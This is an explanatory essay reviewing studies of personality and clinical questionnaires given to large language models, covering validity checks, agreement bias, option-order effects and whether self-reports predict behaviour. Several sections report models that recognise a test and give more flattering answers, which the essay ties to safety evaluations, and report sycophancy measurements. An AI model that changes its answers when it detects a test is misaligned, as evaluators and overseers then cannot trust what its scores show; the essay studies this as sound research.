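*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case for using personality questionnaires on models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers wanted to apply the statistical checks that psychologists use on people. Those checks need many respondents whose answers differ, so the researchers created respondents by varying the prompt.

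In each prompt, the researchers asked the model to answer as a person with a short biography, such as someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the rating scale, which made 1,250 combinations. They treated each combination as one respondent and gave it every questionnaire to see whether a respondent who scored high on one also scored high on another. The questionnaires had 419 statements in all, so each model gave 523,750 answers.

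For each statement, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible ratings, such as "1" to "5", and took the most likely rating as its answer instead of having the model write one. They presented each statement separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

A model had to pass several checks:

- **Reliability.** Each trait's score had to be internally consistent, as measured by Cronbach's alpha and two similar statistics.
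- **Convergent validity.** Scores on the main test, a 300-statement questionnaire called the IPIP-NEO, had to correlate with scores for the same trait on the shorter BFI.
- **Discriminant validity.** That correlation had to exceed the correlations with the other four traits, by an average of at least 0.40.
- **Criterion validity.** Scores had to be related to 11 other questionnaires as they are in people. Agreeable respondents should report less aggression, for example, and neurotic ones more negative feelings.

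The researchers tested 18 models, six of them base models. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Type | Correlation for the same trait | Margin over other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Post-trained | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Post-trained | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Post-trained | 0.90 | 0.51 |
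| Llama 2 70B | Base | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Post-trained | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Post-trained | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Post-trained | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Post-trained | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | Post-trained | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | Post-trained | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Every base model failed. PaLM 62B's alphas ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, and a negative alpha means answers about the same trait tended to move in opposite directions. Five of the 12 post-trained models reached the 0.40 margin: the four in the table and a second Flan-PaLM 62B with different training. Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini narrowly missed it. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family.

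The table also implies that the five traits were not very distinct even in the best models' scores. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores correlate 0.90 with the same trait, which is 0.51 higher on average than with other traits, so its correlations with other traits average about 0.39. For GPT-3.5, that average is 0.56. In people, the Big Five are only weakly correlated with one another.

In the criterion check, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity. The researchers suspect that the abilities that help a model follow instructions and understand language also help it connect traits with related feelings and behaviour.

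Serapio-García and colleagues claim that personality measurements are reliable and valid "in the outputs of some LLMs under specific prompting configurations", and they call the personality "synthetic" throughout. The claim is about how coherently a model answers when it plays 1,250 slightly different people. A model could pass every check without having any personality of its own, just as a novelist can fill in a consistent questionnaire for each character. The checks do not address the usual profile of an assistant with no persona prompt, as in the first table. They do sometimes use stronger language, such as "latent LLM personality levels" in a figure caption.

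### Turning a trait up or down

Serapio-García and colleagues also used prompts to set traits at nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. The prompts combined 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "very". In 11 of 12 models, the scores followed the requested level closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80.

The size of the change depended on the model. Between the lowest and highest settings, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, while Mistral 7B Instruct's moved by only 0.78. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set that trait alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it also set the other four. Even with all five set together, GPT-4o's and Flan-PaLM 540B's scores on each trait moved by at least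 2.5 points on average.

The researchers then checked whether the changes appeared outside questionnaires. They had four models write social media updates under the same prompts and used a separate program to estimate personality from the text. Flan-PaLM 540B used words like "happy" and "relaxing" when prompted to show extremely low neuroticism, and "hate" and "depressed" when prompted to show extremely high neuroticism. Questionnaire scores correlated 0.67 on average with the program's estimates, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

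This is better evidence than a correlation between two questionnaires, but the comparison with people is skewed in the models' favor. The prompts spread each trait from one extreme to the other, and a wider spread of scores usually produces a higher correlation. The same adjectives shaped both the questionnaire answers and the updates. If a prompt tells a model to be extremely anxious, both will sound anxious, so the result shows mainly that the models followed the instruction consistently. It does not show whether a model's answers predict its behavior when no prompt assigns it a personality.

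Serapio-García sees the ease of changing these profiles as a safety and regulatory concern. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), he argues that rules for such systems are pointless if regulators don't know what they are measuring.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

Serapio-García and colleagues told the models which traits to express, but Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, changed the answers without such instructions. They told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that the model was a therapy client and the researcher was its therapist, then asked open questions written for human clients. The therapist promised to keep the model "safe, supported and heard". The researchers then gave the model clinical questionnaires while it was still in the client role, adapting some phrases, such as changing "over the past week"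 to "over your recent interactions with users".

They presented each questionnaire both one question at a time and all at once. The table shows scores for four of the versions they tested. On the anxiety questionnaire, the GAD-7, human scores of 10 to 14 count as moderate and 15 or more as severe.

| Model | Anxiety (of 21), singly | Anxiety, all at once | Trauma-related shame (of 72), singly | Shame, all at once |
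|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 | 72 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 | 1 | 49 |

ChatGPT's result went from moderate anxiety to none, and its score on a separate worry questionnaire fell from the maximum to near the minimum. When ChatGPT and Grok were given a whole questionnaire, they frequently identified it and gave healthy answers. This resembles how people try to look good on a test. Gemini often recognised the questionnaires too but continued to report symptoms, and its Fast version reported far more of them when it was given all the questions together. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client, said it had no feelings and turned the conversation back to the user's well-being.

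The therapist's manner had an even larger effect. Anxiety scores were in the moderate or severe range in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist, 96% with one who used the style of cognitive therapy, and none with a neutral therapist or one who set boundaries. An anxiety score that depends this much on the interviewer is better understood as part of the role the model is playing than as a lasting property of the model.

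The models' stories varied less than their scores. The models described their initial training as a chaotic childhood, later training as punishment and safety testing as betrayal, although no prompt had suggested this. Khadangi and colleagues ran 525 sessions to find out what these themes depended on. Removing the earlier conversation made little difference, so the models weren't simply building on their previous answers. Contradicting the models had no detectable effect. Restricting their vocabulary cut explicit references to training by 93%, but they expressed related ideas in other words. The same themes came up in a simulated performance review with no therapist involved.

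The researchers conclude that each model consistently describes a conflict between being useful and being constrained, and that the setting determines whether it sounds emotional or technical. They do not claim that the models suffer. The themes may be stable simply because a chatbot that has to answer questions about its early life has little to describe except its training, and writing about how such systems learn commonly uses the words "reward" and "punishment".

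## Do the questionnaires measure the same thing in a model as in a person?

GPT-5 rates itself as more conscientious than most people rate themselves, but the comparison means little unless the questionnaire works the same way for both. It doesn't for most of the models tested. Their answers depend heavily on how a statement is worded and how many statements they see at once, and the answers don't group into five traits as people's do. The best-documented problem is that models agree or disagree with statements regardless of content. This problem is smaller in the most capable models, but the tendency to give flattering answers on a recognisable test may be getting worse.

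### Agreeing with both sides

A neuroticism scale usually mixes forward statements ("I worry about things") with reversed ones ("I keep my cool"), and the scorer flips the answers to the reversed ones before averaging. Here are four imaginary respondents who answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Respondent | Average rating, forward | Average rating, reversed | Reversed, after flipping | Trait score | Bias |
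|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Neutral on everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Anxious | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Anxious and inclined to agree | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The trait score is the average of the forward and flipped ratings. The bias is how far the unflipped ratings are from 3 on average. The respondent who agrees with everything claims to be both worried and calm, yet scores 3, the same as one who is neutral throughout. Flipping removes the bias from the trait score only if the scale has equal numbers of forward and reversed statements. With eight forward and two reversed, the same respondent would score 3.6 and look slightly anxious.

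Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured this bias in three chat models and compared it with the bias in about a million people's answers to the same 50 statements. Their measure is twice the bias in the table above. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, a level that fewer than one person in 200 reached.

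In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Jelena Meyer and colleagues looked for the same problem in 56 chat models, including GPT-5.4 and three versions of Claude. They used a 300-statement questionnaire and answers from 20,993 people. For each trait, they correlated respondents' average ratings of the forward statements with their raw ratings of the reversed ones, before any reverse scoring. People who agree that they worry tend to disagree that they keep their cool, so the correlation among people should be negative. Among respondents who differ mainly in how readily they agree, the correlation should be positive.

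| Respondents | Correlation, range over five traits | Share of differences due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.82 to −0.69 | 9–16% |
| Chat models | +0.61 to +0.81 | 81–90% |

The share in the last column is (1 + r)/2 under the researchers' statistical model, where r is the correlation. Five of the language models gave the same answer to every statement, but the correlations stayed positive without them (+0.55 to +0.74). Language models sometimes misread negations, which are common in reversed statements, but leaving out the reversed statements with negations hardly changed the result.

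These percentages describe differences between models, not the make-up of any one model's score. If every model described itself as equally conscientious, even a tiny bias would account for all the variation in their conscientiousness scores. The result is therefore stronger evidence against personality rankings of models than against the claim that assistants share a profile. The models in this panel mostly scored near the middle of each trait, unlike GPT-5 in the previous section, but 46 of the 56 were open models, many of them small.

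The cause of the bias is unclear. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the people who rated answers during post-training may have preferred models that agreed with them. That would explain why models agree too much, but Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards the low end of the scale and others towards the high end.

The bias also makes the models' answers look more reliable than they are. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks with different proportions of reversed items. When few or no items were reversed, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider very consistent. When half were reversed, consistency fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52. The correlation between the proportion of reversed items and consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

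Decision tasks have the same problem as self-reports. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to answer B will appear risk-seeking. The researcher has to make A the risky option half of the time, and the same precaution makes sense for any game with lettered choices.

### Do the five traits appear in the answers?

People who say they are talkative usually also say that they are comfortable around others. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain such patterns across many statements. In its simplest form, it assumes that

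answer = typical answer + loading × trait + noise

A statement's loading on a trait is how strongly it reflects that trait. In a well-made Big Five test, each statement has a large loading on one trait and small loadings on the other four.

Measurement invariance requires both the loading and the typical answer to be the same in the two groups. A model might disagree with "I like to go to parties" because it has no body to take to a party, so a person and a model with equal extraversion would answer differently. The gap in their scores would reflect the model's lack of a body. Some models also refuse to answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites refusal rates near 30% for standard human questionnaires across major models.

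Sühr and colleagues had three models answer the 60-statement BFI-2 as 100 personas, each described in a few short sentences such as "I love to hike". They tested how well the five traits accounted for the answers. The comparative fit index in the table is 1 for a perfect fit, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.95. The ranges cover two set-ups, one in which the model was given each statement alone and one in which it was also given its earlier answers.

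| Respondents | Alpha | Fit of the five traits |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.53–0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.24–0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.29–0.32 |

None of the models produced five clean groups of statements. Yet GPT-4's alphas were higher than people's, so a high alpha doesn't show that the five traits are there.

People's answers also fall well short of the 0.95 threshold, though their figure comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues more broadly that it is unreasonable to hold models to tests of fit and invariance that human groups often fail when researchers compare cultures. This is a fair point about the threshold, but people and models still differ in a more detailed analysis. When Sühr and colleagues divided each trait into three narrower parts, as the BFI-2's designers intended,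 the fit rose to 0.90 for people and was 0.50–0.55 for GPT-4. With an extra factor for the tendency to agree, the human data fit acceptably or nearly so, while the calculation for the models never reached a solution.

A full invariance test compares the loadings in two groups, which is worthwhile only if the five traits fit each group separately. The five traits did not fit the models' answers, so the failure came at the stage before an invariance test. *Position* (2025), which calls for tests designed for AI, points out that a lack of invariance could mean either that the test is flawed or that personality works differently in models, if they have one.

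Several post-trained models passed the validity checks of Serapio-García and colleagues, who chose not to rely on factor analysis. They argued that it was unnecessary if trait scores were reliable and related to other measures as expected. When they did run an exploratory factor analysis, larger post-trained models showed clearer signs of the five factors. The structure may therefore have been missing in Sühr's study partly because of a weakness in the 2023 models the group used.

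### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Something other than the human traits might account for how models differ. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy, values and well-being. They summarised each questionnaire by a single score based on how the models' answers varied, and looked for patterns across the 45 scores.

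One dimension explained 47.1% of the variation, and the next explained 12.0%. The main dimension was strongly related to scores on tests as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for clear-cut answers. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other end more readily endorsed statements that make a respondent look good. Two models with different empathy scores may therefore differ mainly in whether they claim to have feelings.

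To check this reading, the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human would. If models disagree about whether they have an inner life, they should disagree less when describing a typical person's. The statements on which disagreement shrank were closely tied to the main dimension. A score that gave those statements the most weight correlated at 0.86 with models' positions on that dimension.

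Psychology students who did not know the hypothesis also rated 289 of the statements on six properties. Inner-life content and social desirability both helped predict how a statement related to the main dimension, and desirability was the stronger predictor. But the six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation between statements. Agreement bias was not one of the six, so some of this dimension may be the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found.

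The dimension also separated models from the same company. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of the 50 models. A company-wide decision about how assistants should describe themselves can't easily explain such a large gap.

### The layout of the answers

In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) took three question formats from three earlier studies. One listed the options by letter, one by number, and one asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers gave 300 statements to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models in each format, then reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale.

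| ChatGPT's extraversion score | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.57 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.22 | 3.72 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 2.47 | 3.60 |

For ChatGPT, 29 of 30 comparisons between formats showed a statistically significant difference, as did between 19 and 26 for the Llama 2 models. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which reversing the options did not change people's personality scores.

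The differences are real but may have little to do with extraversion. With lettered options in reverse order, ChatGPT averaged about 4 on all five traits, and Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism statements. Agreeing with nearly half of those statements indicates low neuroticism, so a model that gave meaningful answers would not score 4 on all of them. More likely, both models chose "moderately accurate" for almost everything, and the researchers did not flip the scores for the reversed statements. Correct scoring would have put both models near 3 on every trait in that format. The study is therefore strong evidence that the format changes a model's answers, but weaker evidence that it changes a properly scored profile. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) similarly reports that some models' answers changed with the order of the options, while the others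 mostly gave the same answer to every statement.

Researchers can correct for the effect of option order by asking each question with the options in every possible order and averaging the results. Suppose a model chooses option A 80% of the time, whichever answer is labeled A. It then answers "yes" 80% of the time when "yes" is option A and 20% of the time when "no" is. The corrected result is the average, 50%, whatever the question is.

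In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) applied this correction to 43 models' answers to 25 questions from a US census survey. The base models' answers became almost evenly split between the options on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Chat models' answers varied more with the question but were still closer to an even split than to the census answers. GPT-4's answers were the most human-like, but they were closer to the census answers than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

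Census questions are an unusually hard test because an assistant has no sex or health insurance, so an even split between answers is arguably reasonable. It has more basis for answering a statement like "I keep my promises". But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reanalysed opinion surveys from earlier studies of whose views models reflect, and found that models appeared to represent whichever group had the most evenly divided answers. A model can therefore match a group of people because the model has no consistent opinion.

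### Looking good on a recognisable test

Reversed statements don't protect against flattering answers. A respondent who wants to seem calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. Meyer and colleagues' measure counts this pattern as trait rather than bias.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) detected social desirability bias by varying how many of 100 Big Five statements a model saw at once (*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*). Each batch went into a new session. The table shows GPT-4's scores.

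| Trait | One statement at a time | Twenty at a time | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction that people generally prefer, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations. A change that large would move an average person above about 88% of people. Reversing all the statements roughly halved the change, so agreement bias may explain some of it but not all.

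Salecha and colleagues think the models adjust their answers when they recognize a personality test. Given five random statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. But a model that answers 20 statements together might instead be staying consistent with its earlier answers. To separate the two explanations, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test and showed it a single statement. Its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five statements together, which suggests that recognizing the test causes the shift.

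But the scores from single statements aren't necessarily more accurate. Most of them are close to 3, the neutral answer, so GPT-4 may have defaulted to neutral answers when it had little context. If so, the longer test would bring out the assistant's usual self-description rather than hide a less flattering one.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) used a similar design with questionnaires about anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle. O'Malley told four models to answer as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models gave healthier answers when they saw the whole questionnaire. The table shows two of the four questionnaires.

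| Model | Anxiety (of 21), singly | Anxiety, all at once | Alcohol problems, singly | Alcohol problems, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| o1-mini | 14.1 | 8.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 |
| o1 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 7.2 |

Members of the public average about 3 on the anxiety questionnaire, so even the healthier scores would indicate unusual anxiety in a person. GPT-4o mini's answers also indicated more drinking when the prompt contained all the questions, which made it look worse. O'Malley acknowledges that his design can't separate recognition from other effects of a longer prompt. For instance, a full clinical form may make the model's answers sound more clinical, or its mixture of questions may move them towards the middle of the scale.

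Whether a model recognizes a test matters because tests are meant to show what it will do when nobody is testing it. If its answers change when it can identify the test, the score may describe only how it behaves on tests. This applies to safety evaluations as much as to personality questionnaires. However, noticing a test does not always lead a model to give better-looking answers. In Khadangi and colleagues' therapy sessions, Gemini noticed it was being tested, but its answers did not look better.

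### Familiar questions

The standard Big Five questionnaires and their scoring keys are publicly available online, so they are very probably in models' training data. A model could repeat a typical answer to a familiar statement, or use what it has learned about the test to give a coherent set of answers. Newer models may also have learned from published studies that chatbots describe themselves as agreeable and calm.

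Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the statements and found a similar shift towards desirable answers, so the shift doesn't depend on remembering the exact wording. But a paraphrase of "I am the life of the party" is recognisably about extraversion, so familiarity with the Big Five in general could still explain the shift.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models answer familiar questionnaires with less bias. Meyer and colleagues found an average response bias of 0.51 on measures of risk-taking and 0.30 on the personality questionnaire. They suggest this is because training data contain more about personality tests. But the two sets of measures differ in other ways too, and the risk-taking set includes gambling tasks, so familiarity is only one possible reason. A more direct test would use new, unpublished statements written to measure the same traits. If a model's usual profile disappeared,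 its old scores probably depended on knowing the questionnaire.

### What population do the answers represent?

Factor analysis needs respondents whose answers differ, and a single model may not provide any variation. When Sühr and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas, the models gave the same answer every time to most statements, even at higher temperatures. Researchers therefore have to introduce variation, and how they do so determines what the results describe.

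| Source of variation | What the differences reflect |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | The random draw of tokens |
| Persona prompts | What the model has learned about how different people answer |
| Different models | Differences in size, design and training |

Gupta and colleagues object to validating a test with personas, because a single model plays every respondent. The objection is sound if the aim is to measure the model's own traits, but personas are the right population for simulating people. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, argue that simulated answers must not only have plausible averages but also vary as people's do and show the same relationships between traits.

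The missing five-factor structure comes from answers that models gave in character, so it says little about whether the assistant itself has stable tendencies.

The choice of population also affects how large an effect looks. GPT-4o mini's anxiety score fell by about 8 points when the model was shown the whole questionnaire. That drop is 8.6 standard deviations relative to the variation between repeated runs of the model, which barely differ, but 2.4 relative to the variation between people. O'Malley reports both figures but does not test the models' averages against human norms, because 100 runs of one model are not a sample from a population.

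Comparing separate models avoids some of these problems, but models from the same family share much of their design and training. Meyer and colleagues, for example, count the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as two respondents. As a result, 56 models provide less independent evidence than 56 unrelated people would.

### Are newer models easier to test?

Agreement bias has shrunk in the most capable models. Meyer and colleagues tested ten proprietary models in April and May 2026 and found an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for open models. The proprietary models were typically no more biased than the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Among open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size and none of the trends was statistically significant, so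 size alone does not explain the improvement.

The researchers emphasise a less favourable comparison, in which even the best models are well above 0.09, the figure for the average human respondent. They reasonably use an average to remove random noise, but this also cancels out the real biases of people who agree too much and people who disagree too much. Comparing a single model with individual people seems fairer, and by that standard the best proprietary models are close to normal on some traits.

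The test format could still affect the results. Meyer and colleagues varied the order of the options, the way they extracted answers and whether the model saw earlier statements. In all ten combinations, consistency depended on the proportion of reversed items. The bias therefore isn't peculiar to one format, but we can't infer from this how much GPT-5.4's scores would change if someone repeated Gupta and colleagues' comparison.

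Social desirability bias grew with model generation in the data from Salecha and colleagues. When the models were given ten statements at a time instead of one, their scores changed by 0.18 human standard deviations in Llama 2 and 0.98 in Llama 3, and by 0.48 in GPT-3.5 and 1.06 in GPT-4. The later OpenAI models that O'Malley tested don't continue a simple trend, since the reasoning model o1 changed less than GPT-4o on anxiety and depression but more on alcohol.

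In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scores favourably on four of the five personality traits, but no higher than the average person on extraversion. People generally regard extraversion as desirable, so GPT-5 should have scored higher on it if it were simply choosing the answers that sound best.

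## Do a model's answers about itself predict what it does?

A model's answers about itself usually don't predict what it does. Chat models' Big Five scores have been almost unrelated to what the models do in other tasks. Their answers to questions about a specific act predict that act better, but mostly when the models then act in the same conversation.

A trait is a tendency to act, so the central test of a trait score is whether it predicts behavior. Someone who calls a colleague agreeable expects her to help when asked and to give way in small disputes. If people with high agreeableness scores did neither more often than others, the scores would only reflect how they fill in questionnaires. Mei and colleagues' results already gave some reason to doubt chat models' scores, because GPT-4 scored lower on agreeableness than most people but gave away more money.

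A chat model's self-reports and behaviour are both text, so "behaviour" here means doing a task, such as writing a reference letter or deciding how many cards to turn over, rather than describing itself. The distinction is not always clear. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024), an early study, compared models' claimed traits with their answers to a second questionnaire about realistic situations, which is arguably closer to another self-report than to a task.

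### How well people's answers predict their actions

People's answers about themselves predict their behavior only weakly to moderately. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, take two human benchmarks from older psychology. Correlations between a broad trait and a specific act rarely exceed about 0.20, a figure they trace to Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. For the correlation between stated intentions and behavior, they cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner that found about 0.47.

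| What the person reports | Correlation with the act | Share of variation explained | Chance that someone in the top half on the answer is in the top half on the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad trait | 0.20 | 4% | 56% |
| An intention to do that act | 0.47 | 22% | 66% |

The last column assumes that both measures follow a bell curve. Without any information, the chance would be 50%.

People's stated intentions predict their behavior better than their descriptions of their personality do, because a question about intentions names the act and the situation. A cautious person may still drive fast when she is late, but if she says she intends to drive slowly this afternoon, she probably will.

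These human correlations compare different people, and some studies of models likewise compare different models. Others run one model many times under slightly different settings and check whether it acts more cautiously on the runs in which it describes itself as more cautious. This is more like testing whether one person's mood on a given day predicts her choices that day. A model could show no such link between runs and still be more cautious than other models, as its questionnaire answers predict.

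### The personality illusion

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found in *The Personality Illusion* that post-training makes models' self-descriptions more consistent without making them a good guide to behaviour. They first gave the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation (self-control and working towards goals) to six small base models and the post-trained version of each. Each model answered three times under each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures, for a total of 27 sets of answers per model.

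The post-trained models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the base models on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their answers varied less on every trait except agreeableness. The relationships between their traits were also closer to those found in people. For example, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, whereas in the base models self-regulation had no reliable link to neuroticism.

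The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. These were the six small ones and six larger ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B.

| What the model does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them | Risk-taking |
| Pairs names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | Stereotyping |
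| Answers a factual question and states its confidence | Epistemic honesty: does the confidence match the accuracy? |
| Reviews that answer and states its confidence again | Self-reflective honesty: do the two ratings agree? |
| Answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user disagrees | Sycophancy: does it switch to the user's view? |

Research on people suggests which direction many links between traits and behavior should take. For example, extraverts should take more risks, and people with more self-regulation should stereotype less. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the human direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

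If self-reports and behaviour were unrelated, only about 5% of the links should have been significant. More were, so something probably connects them. A system prompt that changes both the questionnaire answers and the card play would be enough to create such a connection, and there is no reason to expect its effects to follow the human pattern.

The largest Qwen model did best, matching the direction found in humans on 82% of all links between answers and behavior, significant or not. GPT-4o matched on 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 64%, but neither was clearly better than chance. The Qwen result may be luck. Even if none of the 12 models' answers were really linked to their behavior, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one model would stand out this much.

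The study also has a weakness that makes a negative result more likely. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, across its 27 settings. Post-training had made the self-reports more consistent, which left little variation to predict behaviour from. If a model always rates itself 4.2 on agreeableness, that score can't explain why it gives way on some runs and not on others.

Their experiment with persona prompts largely avoids this problem, because the prompts changed the scores a great deal. The researchers told the models to be agreeable, then used a statistical model to predict from the scores whether the persona was present. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52. Sycophancy should rise with agreeableness, but its coefficient was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which multiplies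 the odds by only 1.03.

Those figures come from the paper's introduction. Across three ways of writing the persona, the agreeableness coefficient ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 and the sycophancy coefficient from −0.05 to 0.32, with at least one of the sycophancy results statistically significant. The persona's effect on behaviour was much smaller than its effect on the questionnaire, though not always zero. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed the self-reports but had no detectable effect on the card game.

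### Asking about the act itself

The Big Five may have been the wrong questionnaire, since broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people. Kocielnik, Han and most of the same team tested this in the 2026 study by giving 11 models questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act from a person's intention to do it. That intention depends on the person's attitude to the act, what they think others expect and how much control they feel they have. For example, the researchers asked whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it is cautious, as a personality test might.

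For each task, the table shows the type of question that best predicted what the models did. The correlations were calculated within each model, across 54 settings, and then averaged over the models.

| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

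Within one conversation, the average across all question types was 0.40 for the first three tasks, close to the human figure for intentions. Big Five scores did not predict behavior under the same conditions. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant, when chance alone would produce about four. Only one of the three went in the expected direction.

The average falls to 0.25 if implicit bias is included. The more strongly a model stated its intention to sort names without bias, the more stereotyped its pairings were. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a prejudice sometimes show the same reversal. They may be right, but anyone who relied on the model's stated intention would still be misled about how it sorts names.

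### How an earlier answer can create consistency

Within one conversation, the questionnaire itself may create the correlation between a model's answers and its actions, because the questionnaire is still in the model's input when it acts. Each questionnaire in this study asked about one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. Models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just evaluated, without being told to.

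Suppose that half of the questionnaires describe deferring to the user and half describe keeping one's own opinion, and that the model endorses deferring more strongly. If the questionnaire is still in the conversation, the model defers 80% of the time after the deferential version and 20% after the independent one. Its stated intention then correlates with its behaviour, even though it has no lasting tendency to defer or to keep its own opinion. In a new conversation without the questionnaire, it defers 50% of the time whichever version it answered, and the correlation disappears.

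The sycophancy results fit this explanation. The models' self-reports had a correlation of 0.59 between the two set-ups, while their behaviour had a correlation of −0.02. For Qwen 235B, the correlation in behaviour was −0.96, so it tended to be most sycophantic after the questionnaire in the conditions where it was least sycophantic without it. Implicit bias hardly depended on the conversation, with a correlation of 0.98 between the set-ups. The correlation for honesty was 0.45.

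Only two of the 11 models were coherent overall in separate conversations. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score fell from 0.75 within one conversation to 0.65 in separate ones, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen 235B, the exception in the 2025 study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.53 even within one conversation, so it tended to do the opposite of what it had said.

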